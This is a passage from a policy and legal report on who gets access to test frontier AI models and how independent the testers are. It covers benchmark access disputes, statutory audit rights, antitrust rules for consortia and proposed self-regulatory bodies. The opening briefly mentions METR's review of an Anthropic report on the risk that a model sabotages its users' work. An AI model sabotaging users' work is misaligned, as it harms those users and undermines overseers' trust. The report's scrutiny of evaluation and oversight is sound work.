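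Redaction had harmed the public much less a few months earlier. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that a model would sabotage its users' work. It found five redactions and judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without much improving public understanding. The redacted secrets were mostly incidental to the risk. In the November assessment, the methods that speed up research were both the trade secret and the source of the risk, so even a narrow exception for trade secrets could have removed much of the evidence. In such a case, giving a third party, such as a government office, the right to read the full version would help more than shortening the list of exceptions.

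### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the questions

Access can also be unequal in the other direction, when a developer sees more of a test than its competitors do. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent.

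On the same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who would see them. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

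Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI therefore had residual control over a test that would measure its own models, and Epoch AI had to negotiate for anything it wanted to keep back. It arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the rest. But a developer can benefit from access to problems without training on them, for example by learning which kinds to practise, and OpenAI's competitors did not have that opportunity.

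Epoch AI's own test of the released o3 in April 2025 gave a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so this result doesn't show that its earlier figure was dishonest. A harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025 allowed a better check, because OpenAI had access to 28 of the non-public problems but not the other 20. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the other 28. If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the 28 problems available to OpenAI. The numbers are small, but outsiders can make this comparison only because Epoch AI withheld some problems and disclosed the split.

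### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a university project, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, gets replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers could also privately test unreleased models there and choose which to release under their own name.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer tests several variants of equal quality, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing only one variant gives no advantage on average, but the best score among 10 variants will on average be about 15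 points too high, and the best among 27 about 20 points too high.

The study also found large differences in access to data. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of the data from the contests and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received 29.7 per cent, an average of less than 0.4 per cent each. To test how much such data helped, the team trained a model on different mixtures. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture, the model's win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, a relative gain of 112 per cent.

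LMArena, which ran the site, replied that the study contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. It said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit models. A developer that tests more variants may also find a better one. LMArena added that fresh votes after a release correct a lucky score, and that the 112 per cent gain came from an automated test, not human voters.

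The reply is fairly convincing on luck if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta did not do this with Llama 4. An experimental variant tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version the public could download ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as expected, and tightened the rules. The reply is weaker on data, because new votes do not remove what a model has learned from old ones. An invitation open to everyone also gives the most benefit to companies that can afford to build 27 variants. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the rankings, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena also had an interest, because it became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to customers that included model developers.

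A limit on every developer's private attempts would remove most of the advantage. The study proposed such a limit and asked LMArena to publish the scores of all variants, including those a developer withdrew. A testing consortium could easily write both rules into its access agreements, counting a developer and its affiliates as one.

### Access set by statute

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But examiners have a legal right of access, so a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their conclusions. Several laws and proposals would give AI testers a similar right.

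The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require each "very large" developer to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. A developer counts as very large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The duty would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first verifier with room for a client.

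Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the developer to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary, for models used internally as well as released ones. The developer may impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any material limit on its access. The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or soften a bad report first.

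The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and justify what it removed. Trade secrets are among the permitted grounds for redaction, so much of the evidence missing from METR's November assessment might remain secret under the bill. Officials, however, could read the full report and the supporting material. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, they could have the department review it within 30 days. The verifier has no right to request that review.

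A company that refuses access could be fined up to $1 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a year of fines would be about 22 per cent of its average annual revenue. For one with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be 0.7 per cent, which might be cheaper than delaying an important model. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the stronger threat for the largest companies.

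The bill is weak as an access right mainly because the developer chooses the verifier. Section 5 sets no minimum length for the engagement and no limit on the grounds for ending it, although the department's regulations could add both. A developer could respond to a critical report by hiring another licensed organisation. Testers that no developer hires would gain no access.

The European Union's AI Act reduces this problem by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, about four times the American bill's maximum for a year of refusal.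 But the Commission decides when to use the power, so a university that designs a good test still cannot insist on running it.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, goes further for data held by the largest online platforms and search engines. A researcher who wants to study a platform's risks to society applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence and security arrangements and then requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator then decides whether to grant them. A similar procedure for AI models would take the choice of tester away from the developer. It would need stricter security, because a leaked model could do more damage than most platform data, and testers might have to work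 on the developer's premises.

A law could also make testing a condition of sale. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit models to a shared standards body up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the plan does not settle whether the body's access would be guaranteed. A ban on releasing untested models would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, because delay would then hurt them more than the testers. The ban would not cover models that a company uses only internally, but the FRONTIER Act's access rule does cover them.

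## When does competition law oblige a consortium to admit or serve rivals?

A company with no contractual or statutory right of access may still have a claim under competition law (antitrust law in the US). Rivals that run a facility together may *collude*, for example by agreeing to raise prices or delay product releases, or *exclude* competitors that need the facility. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because a consortium that admits every competitor also gives the whole industry a place to collude.

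In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Section 1 matters most to a consortium, which can't avoid it by incorporating. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that the 32 National Football League teams were still separate businesses making an agreement when they licensed their logos through a company they jointly owned.

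### Four American cases

Railroads could hardly reach or cross St Louis without using the bridges, ferry and yards of the Terminal Railroad Association. According to the association's *Appellees' Statement and Brief* (1911), fourteen large railroad systems entered the city, and the railroad companies in the case owned all the association's shares. The owners' contract let another railroad join only if every director agreed. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a combined terminal is lawful depends on how much the owners control, how they got it and how they use it. The justices objected to the power these owners held over outsiders, even though they accepted that the owners might not have used it fully.

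The U.S. Supreme Court preferred to open up the railroad terminal system rather than dismantle it, because a single system was efficient. The owners had to admit any railroad to joint ownership on fair terms. They also had to serve railroads that did not want to become owners, on terms as close to equal as possible. If the owners failed to reform, the Court would break up the combination.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court found a news cooperative's bylaws unlawful because rivals had agreed to put outsiders at a disadvantage. The cooperative had more than 1,200 member newspapers. Its bylaws barred members from giving news to non-members and let them obstruct applications from their competitors. If a member objected, a competing applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10 per cent of everything that members in the same local market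 had paid since 1900. The Court ruled against the bylaws even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without the Associated Press.

The Associated Press could still reject applicants who failed its other entry conditions, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with a member. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the trial court kept the power to act again if this restriction proved too weak.

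*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) made such claims harder to win. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. It expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices as members but lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court held that courts should treat an expulsion as automatically unlawful only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something its competitors need. Otherwise, the excluded firm must prove harm to competition under the rule of reason. The lack of a hearing did not matter, because antitrust law does not guarantee members a fair procedure.

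In *United States v. Visa* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld an order cancelling Visa and Mastercard rules that barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The two networks let their members issue each other's cards, and together they handled about 73 per cent of US card spending by value in 1999. The order took effect in 2004, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government also challenged the banks' overlapping role in governing the two networks, but lost that claim at trial. Even an AI consortium open to everyone could therefore have unlawful membership rules if they stopped members from using a competing cluster or tester.

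### Many owners and one owner

The duty to deal is much weaker when a single company owns the facility. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, mainly because it had abandoned a profitable arrangement for no good business reason.

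*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) limited *Aspen*. A New York law firm complained that Verizon had mishandled orders from rival telephone companies, which hurt the rivals' customers. A telecommunications statute already required Verizon to share its network, and the Court declined to add an antitrust duty. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage firms from building valuable facilities, that courts are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that making rivals negotiate can help them collude. It described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also said it had never endorsed the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which the owner of a facility that rivals cannot do without must share it.

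*Trinko* did not overrule the older consortium cases. The Court explained in a footnote that the railroads and newspapers in those cases had acted together, which is more dangerous than one firm acting alone. The remedy was also simpler because the members had already agreed terms among themselves, so a court could order "nondiscriminatory admission to the club". A frontier developer that builds its own cluster can therefore usually refuse to rent it to a competitor, but the competitor has a better claim to access if five developers build a cluster together and set the terms of membership.

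### The European rules

EU law treats agreements between companies (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) separately from abuse of a dominant position (Article 102). Dominance usually depends on market share. Under the Commission's new guidelines, a lasting share of 50 per cent or more may be enough to show dominance and a share below 40 per cent usually isn't, according to Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU*. Companies can also be dominant collectively. Three developers with 20 per cent each might be collectively dominant if a consortium led them to act as one in the market, but membership alone would not prove it.

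The European Commission (2026) adopted the guidelines in September. They set a stricter test for requiring access to something its owner built only for itself than to something it built for others to use.

| What the dominant owner does | What the company seeking access must generally show |
|---|---|
| Refuses to share something it built only for its own use | The input is indispensable, and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that company |
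| Refuses to license intellectual property | The same, and the refusal prevents a new product that customers may want |
| Denies or restricts access to something it built for others to use, or breaks a legal or contractual duty to give access | The restriction could shut out competitors; the input need not be indispensable |
| Offers access on unfair or unclear terms, or delays its replies | As in the previous row |

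An input is indispensable only if a competitor can neither duplicate it viably nor get an equivalent elsewhere. The claim normally fails if there is a substitute, even a less convenient one. The rule for inputs built for others follows a 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with it. The EU's highest court held that the app's maker did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built the system for outside developers too.

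European rules favour a company seeking access more than American law does after *Trinko*, but only against a dominant owner. A written promise to serve outsiders also matters more in Europe, where a dominant cluster operator's breach of contract can support a competition claim as well as a contract claim. According to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*, the Commission's guidelines bind only the Commission itself, though national courts may follow them.

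### Standard patents: access without membership

The patents behind technical standards show how a shared body can give outsiders access without making them members. A phone must use the same radio methods as the network it connects to, and one company may own a patent on such a method. Before engineers agree on the standard, the method might be worth 10 cents a phone more than the next-best alternative. Once every network uses it, a phone maker might lose $5 a phone by doing without it, so the patent owner could demand almost that much.

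Standards bodies therefore usually ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise covers anyone who wants to make compatible products, including companies that never joined the body. In a dispute over video and Wi-Fi patents, Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of each product, which Microsoft estimated at $4 billion a year. A US judge set the fair royalty at about $1.8 million a year. Microsoft could enforce Motorola's promise to the standards bodies under contract law, without proving that Motorola had broken antitrust law.

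In Europe, competition law also governs negotiations over standard-essential patents. Under *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the owner of such a patent must warn the user and make a specific written offer before seeking an order to stop sales. A user that wants a licence must reply promptly and, if it rejects the terms, make a fair counter-offer. The ruling sets a procedure but does not define "fair", and courts have spent years calculating royalties. American antitrust law has given companies seeking licences less help. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its patents to competing chipmakers, whatever its contracts might require.

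An AI testing body could similarly promise every developer, member or not, the same tests, fees and treatment in the queue. This promise should be easier to enforce than a promise to charge a fair royalty, because fees and waiting times are easy to compare. It would not settle how to test a new kind of model, and members would still have most of the influence over that decision.

### Entry tests, seals and reserved machines

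Suppose the Frontier Model Forum rejects a start-up that says it meets the entry test for frontier developers. Under *Northwest*, the start-up would need to show that the Forum has market power or controls something the start-up needs to compete. Confidential reports of jailbreaks might qualify if customers would not buy a model without fixes based on them, but a competent developer can find many flaws itself.

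The Forum's test is also easier to defend than the Associated Press bylaws, which singled out members' competitors. Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a collection of later rulings on the case, quotes a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court made a similar distinction. A journalist had sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then ran the Golden Globe awards, after it refused her membership. The court pointed out that the Associated Press was large, explicitly excluded competitors and forbade members to deal with outsiders. The Forum would be more exposed to challenge if its members applied their safety conditions strictly to close competitors and leniently to everyone else.

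Universities and civil-society groups would have a weaker claim to admission than rival developers. They do not sell frontier models, so excluding them does little to reduce competition between developers. An independent testing company might argue that exclusion harms competition in testing, but competition law does not require a consortium to admit anyone merely because they would improve the tests.

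Rivals excluded from a seal of approval that buyers demand have a stronger case. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer said that the American Gas Association, whose members included its competitors, had refused to approve its gas burner and had not tested it objectively. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. If cloud providers belonged to an AI testing body and agreed to host only models with its seal, a rejected developer could make much the same argument.

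Open voting can still produce an unfair standard. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members voted 394 to 390 against allowing plastic. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court agreed that the steel companies could be liable even though they had followed the association's rules. Frontier developers could do the same to a testing standard if a consortium let members bring in allies just before a vote.

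Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard and outsiders can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A voluntary seal might meet these conditions until so many customers demanded it that suppliers could not in practice do without it.

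Whether a consortium must share reserved compute depends mainly on whether outsiders have another practical source. A consortium that owns a small part of the available machines can usually keep them for its members. If it controlled nearly all the machines suitable for a certain kind of training, *Terminal Railroad* would become relevant in the US. A European gigafactory built to rent out time would probably fall under the easier test for inputs built for others, but only if its owners were dominant. Dominance may be hard to prove because cloud companies already rent out large amounts of compute. A start-up whose only complaint is that it pays more elsewhere would probably lose.

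Consortia can also reserve models for their members. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to find security flaws in important software, and gave its members exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, which argued that this exclusivity could violate Section 1. The security case for restricting a powerful hacking tool was strong, but it did not justify every choice of members. Anthropic would need a good explanation if a security company inside the group gained a large advantage over an equally trustworthy competitor outside it.

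### Joint delays and the dispute of 2026

Any developer may delay its own model for safety reasons. Competitors that agree to delay together take a legal risk, because their agreement can restrict supply as effectively as a cartel. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Developers could argue that a shared safety test makes models more reliable and so more attractive to buyers, which counts as a benefit to competition. It is much less certain that a court would count protecting people who never buy a model as such a benefit.

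The issue became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a different position on the law. He said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the companies needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down. If so, Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because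 they were describing different activities.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation. On 17 September he said his department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had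 promised to consider "creative solutions" while "cracking down on unlawful collaborations".

In their existing cybersecurity statement, issued in 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC say that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to break the law. The statement gives good support for exchanging jailbreaks or reports of attempted attacks, but says much less about release dates, planned abilities or training spending, which rivals compete on. A consortium could therefore tell all its members about a dangerous flaw and let each decide separately whether to delay a release.

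The agencies also have no general guidance in place. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they were still working on an update when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) appeared in July. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members held no more than 20 per cent of the market. AI Central reports that ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, has proposed a 25 per cent limit for joint research. The largest developers together would probably exceed either limit.

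On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI. In their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they rely almost entirely on public statements and do not dispute that the safety concerns are genuine, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

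The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar views. Showing harm may also be difficult. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case, in which a federal judge rejected consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The *Buist* plaintiffs would similarly have to show which better models they would otherwise have had.

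Smaller developers have a separate complaint. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to large competitors writing the safety rules, not to the rules themselves. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, but *Allied Tube* shows that companies can use standard-setting to exclude rivals.

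### Guidance or an exemption?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether cooperation to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies have neither the legal authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against greater safety. The published answers are anonymous and selective, so they are more useful as arguments than as a poll.

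Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but it protects companies less, and only Congress can create a full exemption. In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A consortium could request one to check its admission rules before it opens. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages, though a court might find it persuasive.

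A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September, lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. The proposal would give an evaluation consortium sensible, limited protection but, as described, would not cover an agreement on the pace of development.

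Government supervision could solve more of the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and courts have held that such supervision can displace antitrust law where the two conflict. A private AI body that copied FINRA's structure without a government supervisor would not have the same protection from antitrust law. If Congress required a test before release, each developer could comply without an agreement among competitors.

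### Slow remedies and missing safety duties

Even a successful case may come too late for an AI start-up excluded from a testing body, which could go out of business long before a judgment. The government sued over the St Louis terminals in November 1905 and won in April 1912. In the Visa case, six years passed between the government's complaint and the end of the unlawful rules. AI can change a lot in that time, as the leading language model six years before December 2026 was GPT-3.

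Recent technology cases have not been much faster. A court ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of online advertising, but it did not decide on remedies until September 2026. It refused to break up the business and instead required Google to make its systems work with competitors' systems, under six years of monitoring. Google plans to appeal. A consortium can act much faster if its charter gives rejected applicants written reasons and an independent decision within, say, 30 days.

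Competition law also does little for safety. If a testing body admits every developer on equal terms and gives them all the same test, there may be no exclusion claim, even if the test is too weak to catch serious dangers. A strict test could lead to more lawsuits, because developers that fail it have a reason to sue. A court can order a consortium to treat an applicant fairly, but it will not usually decide how dangerous a model must be to fail the test.

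The threat of lawsuits may also discourage useful work. A company's lawyers might advise it not to warn competitors about a flaw if the warning would reveal when its next model is due. There is no good estimate of how often this happens. Lehane's statement suggests that legal risk has not stopped the largest companies from talking, and Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But smaller members with less money for legal advice may be more cautious, which could give the frontier developers even more influence over shared tests.

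## Can a testing body paid for by AI developers be independent of them?

Competition law leaves open how strict a test should be, which depends largely on who pays the testers and what they stand to lose by reporting a bad result.

### Who pays for testing now

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. System cards are the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. Of the 519 evaluations the study mapped, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card.

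Several developers' model cards name the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The same few foundations, companies and government bodies recur among the evaluators' funders. They provide a significantly larger share of the funding than they would if it were distributed at random. This rules out coincidence, but the explanation may still be innocent, since few funders may be interested in such specialised work.

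The study covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network could be larger or more dependent on developers. A count of evaluations also gives a short benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing. System cards are a selective source because, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, developers can draw attention to particular findings by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in the cards.

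Few outside evaluators are available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws partly on its contributors' own experience, names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among a small number of specialised private evaluators, several of which focus on particular risks. These evaluators mostly test what models can do and seldom examine a company's security or management.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from AI developers with 248 outside sources and found that the developers' reporting on social issues such as bias, privacy and labour was sparse and often superficial. A common testing body could easily have the same gaps if developers paid for it and also chose what it tested.

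The largest new source of money is Anthropic, itself a developer. In September 2026, it and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, which pays for their work directly. Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to take over the cost eventually, and acknowledges that nobody has settled on a funding model.

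Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic's business than a small non-profit would. But it helps companies and governments deploy new technology, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the leading developers.

### An accord that leaves the choice of auditor to the developer

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company agreed to set up four layers of control: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

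The committee is a useful addition because an auditor who reports only to the managers responsible for a model has little protection if those managers dislike the findings. But the committee's members are still directors of the company, with duties to its shareholders.

The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. In practice, this leaves each company to pick its own auditor and method. The accord is also voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

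Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or ask for a review so narrow that it missed the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria and have outsiders review the quality of their work. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

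A legal duty to have an audit does not necessarily make the auditor independent. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to check their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is mandatory, but the developer is still the auditor's customer.

### Hassabis's proposal

A common body could end this dependence on individual customers, even if the industry as a whole paid for it. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes one modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of compute. The government would oversee it. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members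 should hold a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

The body would set benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. Developers would submit those models for review before release. Review would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, and then it would become a condition of release in the US. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. Smaller models from start-ups or universities would be exempt.

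Developers would have the most influence in the early years. They would supply most of the money, decide whether to submit their models, and advise on the tests. The body would only later have the staff to write tests that it kept secret from them. Hassabis sets no date for introducing secret tests or for making testing compulsory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a clear timetable for making them compulsory.

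The heads of the other leading laboratories preferred different arrangements. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum under US leadership, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. A public agency would depend less on industry money, but a president could still pressure it.

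### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government seemed interested at first. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan under which the SEC would supervise the new body. But a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

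The three companies then decided to go ahead by themselves. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to later reports cited by Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a developer that broke its rules.

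In early December 2026, the authority still appeared to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported that it formally launched in October, but there is no reliable confirmation from the companies or from news organisations with their own sources.

Certifying auditors could be the authority's most important power. The accord doesn't define "independent", so the authority's definition might well become the usual one. The companies being audited would then help decide which firms were qualified to audit them, and would choose which of those firms to hire. If they certified only firms they already knew, a stricter new firm might never get to compete.

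### How FINRA works

FINRA's strength comes mainly from the law. Almost every US firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects their records and punishes breaches. The SEC approves the rules and can overturn the punishments. Expelling a firm in effect bars it from the industry, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. In November 2024, three federal judges stopped FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

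| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes | Not at first; later, to release frontier models in the US | No legal duty planned |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Yes; agency not named | None planned |
| Board | More public than industry members | Majority independent | Not announced |
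| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the industry | Exclusion of a model from the US market | Not announced |

The developers' own plan therefore copies FINRA's form but lacks compulsory membership and a government supervisor, the two features that give FINRA most of its power. A developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling models unless its customers insisted on a certificate.

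The companies cannot easily add a supervisor later by agreement. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, and its expertise is in securities. Congress would probably have to give another agency that authority or extend the SEC's.

FINRA's board has between 22 and 25 members, according to its April *Election Notice* (2026). One seat is for the chief executive, ten are for the industry, and the rest are for public governors, who have no material tie to the industry. FINRA reported 12 public seats in January 2026. The board appoints the public governors from a list its nominating committee draws up, and governors normally may not serve more than two consecutive three-year terms.

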